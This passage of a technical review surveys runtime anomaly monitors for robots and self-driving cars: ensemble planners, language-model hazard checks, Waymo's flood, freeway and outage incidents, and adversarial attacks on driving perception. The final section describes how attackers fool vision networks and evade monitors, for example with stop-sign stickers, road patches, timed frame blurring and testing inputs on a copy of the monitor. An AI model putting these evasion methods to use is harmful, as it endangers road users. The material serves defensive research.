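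The reply about scarce data is right that training on some failures doesn't guarantee recognition of others. The clearest evidence is SAFE-MLP's fall from 0.87 to 0.64 on the real arm. But novelty scores do not solve that problem, because even successful attempts at a new task look somewhat unfamiliar. In Park and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA, five such scores had balanced accuracies between 0.53 and 0.76 on known tasks and between 0.49 and 0.64 on new ones.

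Failures are scarcer on some robots than on others. Gu and colleagues collected 390 failures on a real arm because current VLA models fail often and a dropped marker does little harm. Collecting 30 failures takes about 60 runs if a policy succeeds half the time and about 3,000 if it succeeds 99% of the time, so this kind of training data becomes harder to collect as policies improve.

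## Driving planners that check their own plans

Driving researchers can't crash a car hundreds of times to train a monitor, so they have far fewer failures to learn from than robot-arm researchers do. A planner can instead learn from good or uneventful trips alone and compare each new plan or scene with them. If the new plan or scene matches them poorly, the planner can choose another path or prepare a fallback before anything goes wrong.

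### Several models of one expert driver

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced an early planner of this kind, robust imitative planning (RIP). It uses a network that learns from an expert's trips to give any path y in a scene x a likelihood q(y | x), which is high if the expert would probably have driven that path. RIP trains several such networks, each on a different random sample of the trips. In familiar scenes they mostly agree, but in unfamiliar ones each extrapolates differently. Their disagreement about a path is the variance of their scores,

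u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)],

where k numbers the networks.

The planner also uses the scores to choose its path:

y* = arg max over y of { minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y) }.

The minimum is the score from the network that rates the path lowest, and the last term favours paths that end near the goal G. A second version of RIP replaces the minimum with the average over all networks.

The two versions can choose different paths. Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts reaches a roundabout, and three networks score two paths that end at the same place.

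| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Around the island | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

The average selects the straight path across the island because two networks score it highly. The worst case selects the path around the island. A very low score from one network still lowers the average a lot, because it is an average of logarithms. If network 3 had scored the straight path at −14, the average would have been −5.3 and both versions would have selected the path around the island.

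### The CARNOVEL test scenes

Filos and colleagues built the CARNOVEL benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Every planner learned from the simulator's autopilot driving in one town, then attempted 27 routes with features that town lacked, ten times each. The table shows the share of runs completed without a collision or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Busy town | Roundabouts |
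|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 47% | 20% |
| Several networks, best score | 69% | 75% | 51% | 6% |
| RIP, average score | 84% | 98% | 65% | 38% |
| RIP, worst score | 87% | 88% | 63% | 42% |

Extra networks don't help by themselves. In the second row, a planner that relies on the most optimistic of its networks did worse at roundabouts than one with a single network. The differences between the two versions of RIP are small compared with the variation between runs. In an earlier test, the single-network planner trained in one ordinary town, drove in another and succeeded almost every time, so that test revealed little about unfamiliar roads.

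Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and checked whether its uncertainty four seconds earlier could have warned of the crash. Disagreement among RIP's networks was a useful warning sign, but a single network's likelihood was not.

A variant called AdaRIP requests that an expert take over when the disagreement passes a threshold, and then learns from the expert's actions. It resembles DAgger, except that it makes the request only when its uncertainty is high. Its success rate on the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues warn that such a system can forget earlier skills as it learns new ones. The simulator's autopilot served as the expert and could take over at once, whereas a person would first have to notice the request and understand the scene.

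### Networks that are wrong together

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If network 3 had also given the straight path a score of −1, the variance would have been zero, and both versions of RIP would have driven across the island without a warning. Shared errors are plausible because the networks have the same design and learn from overlapping samples of the same trips.

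The worst-case version of RIP failed in 58% of the roundabout runs, which shows that an ensemble can be far from solving the problem. The figure doesn't measure how often the networks were wrong together, because RIP sometimes detected that a scene was unfamiliar but still found no safe path through it.

Later papers, such as *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022), used CARNOVEL to compare new planners with RIP. *Mimir* (2025) points out that an ensemble also takes more computation to train and deploy than one network. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) instead used a diffusion model to draw 128 candidate paths for each moment. A simple safety rule based on these paths improved the driving score in simulation by 1.7%.

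### Familiar objects in a misleading combination

A self-driving car can mistake traffic lights carried as cargo on a truck for working signals. Its object detector is still correct, because there are traffic lights in the picture. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies. Its test scenes in CARLA include a truck like this one and a stop sign pictured on a billboard, both based on documented failures of self-driving systems.

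Monitors that look for unfamiliar objects or unreliable detections tend to miss these scenes, because each object looks normal. Recognising them takes some general knowledge, such as the fact that traffic lights carried on a truck don't control traffic. Large language models have much of this knowledge, but they can take seconds to answer.

### A fast comparison and a slow judgement

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, by Sinha and colleagues, addresses the delay with AESOP, a method that splits the work into two stages. An open-vocabulary detector first describes the objects in the camera image and their setting in words, for example "traffic light on a truck". A small language model then turns this text and the robot's task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

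AESOP then compares the new embedding e with the stored embeddings eᵢ of ordinary scenes. The simplest anomaly score is

s(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose 95% of ordinary scenes have a similarity of at least 0.93 to some other ordinary scene. The threshold is then −0.93. If the closest match to a new scene has a similarity of only 0.88, the score is −0.88, which is above the threshold, so AESOP raises an alarm. On the computer used for the drone tests, describing and embedding a scene took about 0.05 seconds.

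The alarm starts the second stage, in which a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly matters. The model receives the description and a list of fallbacks, writes out its reasoning, and outputs a decision to carry on or use a particular fallback. On average, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds.

### Keeping the fallbacks available during the wait

The taxiing aircraft had one fallback and began it as soon as the alarm sounded. AESOP has several and can't select one until the language model responds, by which time some may no longer be feasible.

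Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres a second when the alarm sounds, 60 metres before a motorway exit. Its fallbacks are to take the exit or to stop on the hard shoulder, and the language model needs three seconds to choose. If the car keeps its speed, it passes the exit after 2.4 seconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it covers 52.5 metres in the three seconds and slows to 10 metres a second, so it can still do either. If the model took 18.9 seconds, the car would have to stop before the exit and wait, but stopping takes 62.5 metres, so it would have had to slow down before the alarm or give up the exit.

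AESOP extends the taxiing aircraft's model predictive control (MPC) to several fallbacks. At every step the controller computes a normal plan and a recovery plan for each available fallback. As before, all the plans start with the same action, but the recovery plans now also remain identical for K steps, the longest time the language model may take:

uⁱₜ₊ₖ = uʲₜ₊ₖ for k = 0, …, K,

where uⁱ and uʲ are the actions in any two recovery plans. After an alarm the robot follows the shared part, which usually means slowing down. When the answer arrives, every fallback offered to the language model is still possible, and the robot either switches to the chosen one or returns to its task.

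Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot stays within its permitted states and reaches the chosen fallback within the planning horizon. The proof assumes that the robot moves as the controller predicts and that the language model's answer arrives within K steps. It guarantees that at least one fallback is always available, but not that all of them are, and it doesn't cover whether the model chooses the right one.

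### Tests with drones

In 500 simulated delivery flights with a hazard, the drone always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A version of the taxiing aircraft's controller, which flew on normally until the model answered, reached it in 23% of flights. A controller that planned a recovery only after the model answered did so in 15%. The 100% success rate follows from the proof, because the simulation assumed that every answer arrived within 1.5 seconds, but the other two rates show how much the waiting time matters. A flight counted as a success even if the language model had made a poor choice.

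Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, theirs diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied it hovered in a holding zone. A previously unseen keyboard on the ground triggered the fast stage. The drone slowed down until GPT-3.5 classified the keyboard as harmless, then landed as planned.

They set K to 4.3 seconds, which was longer than 95% of 500 timed answers. No answer took longer than this during the flights, but about one in 20 could be expected to, and the guarantee would not cover those. The drone also flew at less than 1 metre a second, so it covered little distance while waiting for an answer.

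### False alarms and missed hazards

For driving, Sinha and colleagues tested only anomaly detection, on CARLA images that included the billboard and the truck. All the anomalies in this test were dangerous.

| Method | Anomalies caught | Ordinary scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 95% | 5% |
| Embeddings from MPNet (110 million parameters) | 69% | 5% |
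| GPT-4, direct answer from a text description | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning from the image | 89% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the object detector's features | 40% | 13% |

A small language model with a memory of ordinary scenes did better than a much larger one that judged each scene from general knowledge. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the memory, which shows what is normal for that particular vehicle.

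The results for embeddings assume perfect descriptions of each scene. With the object detector's real output, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. The detector often labeled real stop signs as images of stop signs, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the simulator's artificial graphics. Mistral's false alarm rate also rose from 5% to 19% when the memory contained no scenes from the routes where anomalies appeared. A version that embedded the images directly with CLIP flagged 57% of ordinary scenes, because it classified new scenery as anomalous.

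Even a 5% false alarm rate could make a car spend about 60% of an uneventful trip waiting. This assumes that the monitor checks ten scenes a second, that false alarms are independent, and that each one makes the car hold back for 3.1 seconds while GPT-3.5 answers. The share would be smaller if the alarms came in clusters.

The slow stage also makes mistakes. In a text-only test about an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones when it wrote out its reasoning. When it had to answer at once, it chose a fallback for 65% of the dangerous anomalies. If a fast stage catches 95% of hazards and a slow stage acts on 89% of those, about 85% of hazards lead to a fallback, assuming the two stages' errors are independent.

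Later models still make these mistakes. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal. It flagged one truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck was not aligned with the road.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the car's action suits the scene. A vision-language model takes a short stretch of video, predicts what a careful driver would do next, and compares this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 77% of unsuitable actions and wrongly flagged 12% of suitable ones.

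In a version of the test with a hand-picked cutoff time for each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a pictured stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose in use. Failures to react are usually more dangerous. Adejumo and colleagues chose part of their prompt by testing more than 30 wordings on the same clips, so the overall figures may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

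### What faster models change

Some language models are now fast enough to run while a car drives. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a vision-language-action (VLA) model from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation of the scene before it produces each path. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 25 metres a second travels about 2.5 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version without written reasoning.

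The delay is so short that the planner hardly needs a special plan for the wait. But the explanation and the path come from the same network, so if it mistakes the lights on a truck for a traffic signal, it may brake and give a plausible reason for braking. Ensemble members that make the same mistake pose a similar problem, and a separate monitor could still help. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also reports that reasoning remained the largest source of delay in a related model. AdaThinkDrive, a model described in the Alpamayo-R1 paper, reasons in words only when it needs to, which restores the division between fast and slow processing within a single network.

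Separate monitors have also become faster, with some loss of reliability. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) used more efficient code and compressed weights to cut the time for one judgement from about 25 seconds to half a second. On photographs of road damage, 83% of the alarms from a compressed version of their model were correct, but it found only 47% of the damaged roads. On video, the same kind of compression reduced the share of anomalies caught to 10.6%. More accurate monitors can still be very slow. The one built by Adejumo and colleagues took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor.

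Other recent systems keep a slow model but run it at a different time. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) run the slow model before any alarm. While a drone flies normally, a vision-language model looks for places to land, such as empty flat roofs, and another model lists possible dangers, such as fire or injury to a worker. After an alarm, the drone only has to compare nearby objects with this list, using embeddings, and plan a path to a stored landing place.

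In three tests of recognising unsafe situations, the best embedding model reached balanced accuracies of 97%, 90% and 90%. The best reasoning model, queried at run time, reached 83%, 86% and 87%. However, a different embedding model was best in each test, and the one that scored 97% for boats scored only 73% for a walking robot. A poorly chosen embedding model could therefore be less accurate than the slower reasoning model.

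The slow model can also be run during training. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to label one video frame in ten as safe or unsafe, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier took 9 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2.9 seconds for GPT-5-mini over a network connection. In familiar kinds of scene, it caught 94% of unsafe frames, slightly more than GPT-5-mini, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 90% compared with 94%.

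In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, the classifier flagged 8.3% of frames. Cheng and colleagues reduced this to 0.98% by changing the classification only when the score clearly crossed into the safe or unsafe range. That would still be about 350 flagged frames an hour at ten frames a second. The classifier was trained only on emergency vehicles, roadworks and school buses, so it would probably not react to traffic lights on a truck. A general model queried during the trip might recognise a situation missing from the training data.

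In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the car queries a large model in the cloud only if the answer is likely to improve the plan. Suppose an object in the car's lane is either a plastic bag, with 80% probability, or a rock. Driving on has a penalty of 10 if it is a bag and 100 if it is a rock, and steering around it has a penalty of 12 either way. Without more information, the car should steer around it. If the model identified the object, the car could drive on for a bag and steer around a rock. The expected penalty would then be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, so the answer is worth 1.6. If the same object were on the verge, driving on would have a penalty of 10 in both cases, and the answer would be worth nothing, however uncertain the object detector was.

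Their system estimates this gain by simulating the plan under several plausible versions of the scene, while an MPC controller in the car keeps control throughout. In CARLA, it made 50% fewer unnecessary requests than consulting the cloud at fixed intervals and raised the success rate by more than 6%. The improvement depends on the list of plausible versions, because if the car misidentifies an object with full confidence, the system sees no uncertainty to resolve and sends no request.

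## Waymo's robotaxis and flooded roads

Detecting a hazard doesn't help if the planner responds badly to it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, detected water across the road ahead and drove into it. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

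Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the road had a speed limit of 40 mph, and the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The defect is that on faster roads the car may slow down for such water but not stop. Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they ran the same driving software.

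### Why slowing down was not enough

In the San Antonio flood, the Waymo car's software detected the danger and changed the car's speed, but did not rule out its path. An anomaly-detection benchmark would have counted the detection as a success. Tesla's monitor allegedly warned drivers too late or not at all, whereas the Waymo car had no driver to warn.

Slowing down for a pothole reduces the impact, but deep water can float or disable a car even at walking pace, so the harm depends much less on speed. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 20 to stopping on a fast road, because another car may hit the robotaxi from behind. It assigns a penalty of 1,000 to driving into impassable water at any speed, and none to driving through a shallow puddle. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 2%.

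Now suppose the planner treats water like a pothole and assumes that the penalty falls with the square of the speed. At 10 mph instead of 40, the penalty drops from 1,000 to 62.5. The planner will now drive on unless the chance of impassable water exceeds 32%.

Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such risks, and the cause field in the recall report is blank. The defect is limited to faster roads, where stopping is itself dangerous, so one guess is that the software was set to avoid stopping there.

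Slowing down was still a reasonable first step. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only about 3 metres from 10 mph. A slow car can examine the water for longer and still stop at the edge, much as the drones with several fallbacks slowed down while they waited for a language model's answer. The robotaxis seem to have lacked a rule requiring them to stop at the edge unless they had established that the water was shallow.

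### Keeping the cars away from water

On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This interim remedy narrows the cars' operational design domain but does not change what a car does if it still encounters deep water.

A month later, on 20 May, heavy rain and blocked storm drains flooded streets across Atlanta, and an empty Waymo got stuck. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that official alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer a question about floods that a weather forecast can't predict, such as those from a burst water main.

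A passenger also told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. Pulling over is a sensible response to most problems, but floodwater may be deeper at the side of the road than in the middle. Waymo suspended service in six cities after that week's storms (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

In November, Waymo tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. These incidents happened on city streets, so they may not involve the defect in the recall. Stopping at a flooded junction is also better than driving into a creek, although it holds up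 traffic.

NHTSA's acknowledgement letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a permanent remedy. Later that month Waymo was still working on software updates for flooded roads. It does not appear to have announced a final remedy by early December, more than seven months after the San Antonio flood.

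### Closed freeway lanes

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described cars that drove past ramp-closure signs, which suggests a simple detection failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which the cause is less clear.

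Waymo describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April, six cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo, the software in the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

Only the Phoenix incidents are therefore clearly detection failures. Some of the Bay Area cars may have recognised the cones but still entered the closed lane because the planner rated something else as more dangerous. That would resemble the San Antonio incident, where the software had the relevant information but gave it too little weight. Engineers need to know which failure occurred, because training a network on more pictures of cones won't correct a planner that ranks hazards wrongly.

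Waymo's software update addressed both possibilities. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority than other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down suits this hazard better than it suits a flood, because a slower car is less likely to hit a worker and does less harm if it hits one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the update.

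*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents after the update, between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles but has no final remedy, so Waymo is handling freeways as it handles floods, by keeping its cars away for now.

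In some other incidents, the cars responded correctly at first but stopped responding too early. A second November recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would assume the officer was still there, but a planner that reacts only to what its sensors currently detect may treat the instruction as over.

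NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a December 2025 recall over cars stopping for a school bus and then driving past while the bus was still stationary. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall's software update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it.

### The San Francisco power outage

A car that stops and requests help avoids many of these mistakes, but someone must be available to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" from a remote assistant before it proceeds. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

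The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog that left cars waiting at junctions. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, which KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes as lasting two minutes or more. Some reports described this as 1,500 stranded cars, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

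The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that stopped Waymos also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews and spent 53 minutes on hold during one. Stalled robotaxis blocked other robotaxis too. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

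Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. and paused the service only at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). A single car at a dark signal can't tell whether other signals have failed too, but Waymo could have seen hundreds of similar requests arriving from one city. Waymo told city supervisors that it had wanted to complete trips in progress and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

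### A help desk sized for independent requests

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars. Suppose, for illustration, that each car requests help once an hour on average and each request takes an assistant one minute. The fleet would then make about 50 requests a minute, which would keep about 50 assistants busy.

If the requests are independent, the number in progress varies by about √50, or seven, around that average. The 20 spare assistants are nearly three times that variation, so by this calculation only about one request in 200 has to wait, and the desk looks generously staffed.

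Now an outage affects 800 of the cars, and each of these needs confirmation after every five minutes of driving. The requests are no longer independent, because they have the same cause. At first nearly 200 arrive each minute, and 70 assistants can answer only 70. The queue stops growing only because cars that are waiting make no new requests. If W is the wait in minutes, and the desk answers requests in the order they arrive, it settles where

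800/(5 + W + 1) + 2,200/(60 + W + 1) = 70.

The first term is the number of requests answered each minute for cars in the outage. Each of these cars drives for five minutes, waits W minutes and gets one minute of help. The second term is the corresponding number for the rest of the fleet. Solving for W gives a wait of about 14 minutes. At any moment, about 560 of the 800 cars in the outage are then standing still, along with about 400 cars in cities with working traffic lights.

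| Assumed situation | Assistants | Average wait | Cars in the outage that are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, request every 5 minutes of driving | 70 | 14 minutes | About 560 |
| Same, with twice the staff | 140 | 1.6 minutes | About 170 |
| Outage, request every 30 minutes of driving | 70 | A few seconds | Almost none |

Doubling the staff helps a lot, but about 90 of the 140 assistants would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. To do this, Waymo now gives its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". But the confirmation checks presumably prevented some mistakes, and cars that request fewer checks will have to avoid those mistakes themselves. Waymo has also introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems, which could keep an outage in one city from stranding cars in another.

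In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues instead for less dependence on people. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one.

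Riggs has a point about the connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, although Waymo mentions only the backlog in its account. More assistants would not help a car that can't reach them. But a car can pull over automatically only if there is a free and safe place at the roadside, which may be hard to find in gridlock or a flood.

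Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. That line has the same problem, because a disaster that strands hundreds of cars will also make many crews call at once.

### Waymo's safety figures

These incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving. By its own figures, the company provides over half a million trips a week, and its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It also reports an 88% reduction in San Francisco in crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), show its cars to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

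At half a million trips a week, the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November work out to about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip would be higher, because many trips don't use a freeway. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents.

Crash statistics also leave out much of the harm in these cases. The San Antonio car was empty, and a delayed ambulance does not count as a crash. A long driving record is also weaker evidence about shared anomalies, because they provide fewer independent samples. In 170 million miles, Waymo's cars have had a very large number of nearly independent chances to hit a pedestrian, but have probably experienced only a few large power outages.

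## Inputs altered by an attacker

A flood or a power cut can affect many robotaxis at once, but an attacker can deliberately seek out the situations they handle worst. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, cites two earlier experiments with such attacks. In one, stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a speed limit. In the other, patches on the road surface made a production lane-centring system steer out of its lane.

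Many accidental anomalies do no harm because the network still handles them correctly, but an attacker keeps only the alterations that cause an error. A high detection rate on accidental anomalies also gives less protection against an attacker. Even if a monitor catches 95% of them, an attacker who can try inputs on a copy of the monitor needs to find only one that it misses, and can then use that input repeatedly. Conformal guarantees don't help much here, because the attacker benefits from choosing inputs unlike the calibration data. An attacker may even want to trigger the alarm, if the fallback is to stop in fast traffic.

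An attacker can also choose when to alter the input. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera images of two end-to-end driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The networks processed 20 frames a second. The table shows the driving score when some of the frames were blurred. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

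| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Blurring fewer than two frames a second cut Transfuser's score to 36, which matches the penalty for two collisions with other vehicles. The exact figures mean little, because they come from a single route of 1.1 km. Another kind of disturbance left the score at 100 when it affected every fourth frame, but cut it to 22 when it affected only every 11th. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on whether the disturbance covers something important at that moment. An attacker could wait for such a moment, which their disturbances hit only by chance.

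A monitor can fail to flag altered images as unusual. A novelty detector that Sahu and colleagues tested identified blurred frames perfectly, but did no better than guessing on subtle changes that made the network detect objects that weren't there.

### Comparing the observed frame with a predicted one

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, proposed an early defence made for systems that act repeatedly. It exploits the fact that a policy's past frames and actions contain information about what the present frame should look like. A prediction network, which is a dynamics model for images, uses them to generate an expected frame x̂ₜ. The policy π then processes both the expected frame and the observed frame xₜ, and the anomaly score is the total difference between the two sets of action probabilities:

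D = Σₐ |π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ)|.

The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. Suppose a policy can move up, move down or stay still, and gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the expected frame. If the probabilities on the observed frame are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1, D is 0.1. If an alteration changes them to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, D is 1.4, out of a maximum of 2.

The lunar lander's detectors compared predicted states with actual ones. Comparing the actions the policy would choose in each state instead avoids alarms over slightly blurred predictions that don't change the action. It also suits this kind of attack, because an attacker achieves nothing by altering the input unless the action changes.

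Lin and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game they trained the prediction network on a million frames of ordinary play, so it needed no examples of attacks. They then altered about half of the frames in each test run, using three standard techniques, and counted only the alterations that changed the policy's action. The three baselines came from image classification and used one frame at a time. One filtered the image, one was an autoencoder, and one ran the policy 30 times with random parts switched off to estimate its uncertainty. Lin and colleagues report precision-recall curves, which show that their method generally did better than the baselines in all five games.

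After an alarm, the policy can act on the expected frame instead of the observed one. Agents that did this kept most of their performance even when an attacker altered a large share of the frames, while agents that responded to an alarm with a random action did not.

This substitution would be risky on a road. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, the predicted frame may still show an empty street. The policy would brake given the observed frame but not the predicted one, so the monitor would raise an alarm. If the car then acted on the predicted frame, it would keep driving. Lin and colleagues restrict their claims to games and controlled settings such as indoor robots, where a network can predict the next frame accurately. In Pong, detection improved as the prediction network became more accurate.

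Lin and colleagues' attacker knew the policy's weights but not that a monitor existed. They argue that an attacker who knew about the monitor would also have to alter earlier frames to mislead the prediction network, which would make the attack easier to notice. They did not test this.

### Checking a label against motion

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves like the class that the object detector has given it. This check is narrower than predicting a whole street scene, which is hard. If an attacker makes the detector label the car ahead as a person, the following car may brake hard on a motorway. To detect such attacks, PercepGuard uses a second network that receives only the object's bounding boxes over time and predicts a class from their shape and movement. If the two classes differ, PercepGuard raises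 an alarm.

On real driving video, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks, with false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary objects. Detection fell to 85.6% when the attacker also tried to deceive PercepGuard, because an alteration can change the shape of the boxes as well as the label. Man and colleagues then had PercepGuard also check the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. In simulation, this raised detection back to 99%, since a "person" keeping pace with a car at motorway speed is implausible whatever the shape of the box. In trials with real vehicles, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

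A newer defence also tries to restore the right label. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) computes one set of class probabilities from an object's appearance, P_vis, and another from its motion, P_kin. The disagreement between them is

E = Σ_y (P_kin(y) − P_vis(y)) log(P_kin(y) / P_vis(y)),

where y runs over the classes. When E exceeds 0.2, the system uses the label from motion. Suppose there are only two classes, and motion gives "car" a probability of 0.8. If appearance gives "car" 0.9, E is about 0.08 and the system keeps the label from appearance. If appearance gives "car" only 0.1, E is about 2.5 and motion overrides it.

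On the driving dataset nuScenes, the method corrected 92.1% of the labels that an attack had changed. The best earlier method, from *PhySense* by Yu, Li and colleagues, corrected 86.5% and took about twice as long. The new method corrected 72.4% when attackers knew about it and had its weights. Hard braking by an ordinary car could also push E briefly over the threshold, because it is an unusual movement.

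### Other objects and other networks

A monitor can also check a label against the rest of the scene, since a boat is unlikely among cars at a junction. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) uses a language model to judge whether the detected objects belong together. According to the paper, this method misses a false label that suits the scene, such as "horse" beside a person, and flags real objects in unusual places. A real boat in an odd place is a false alarm for a system that looks only for attacks, but the alert might still be useful to a planner.

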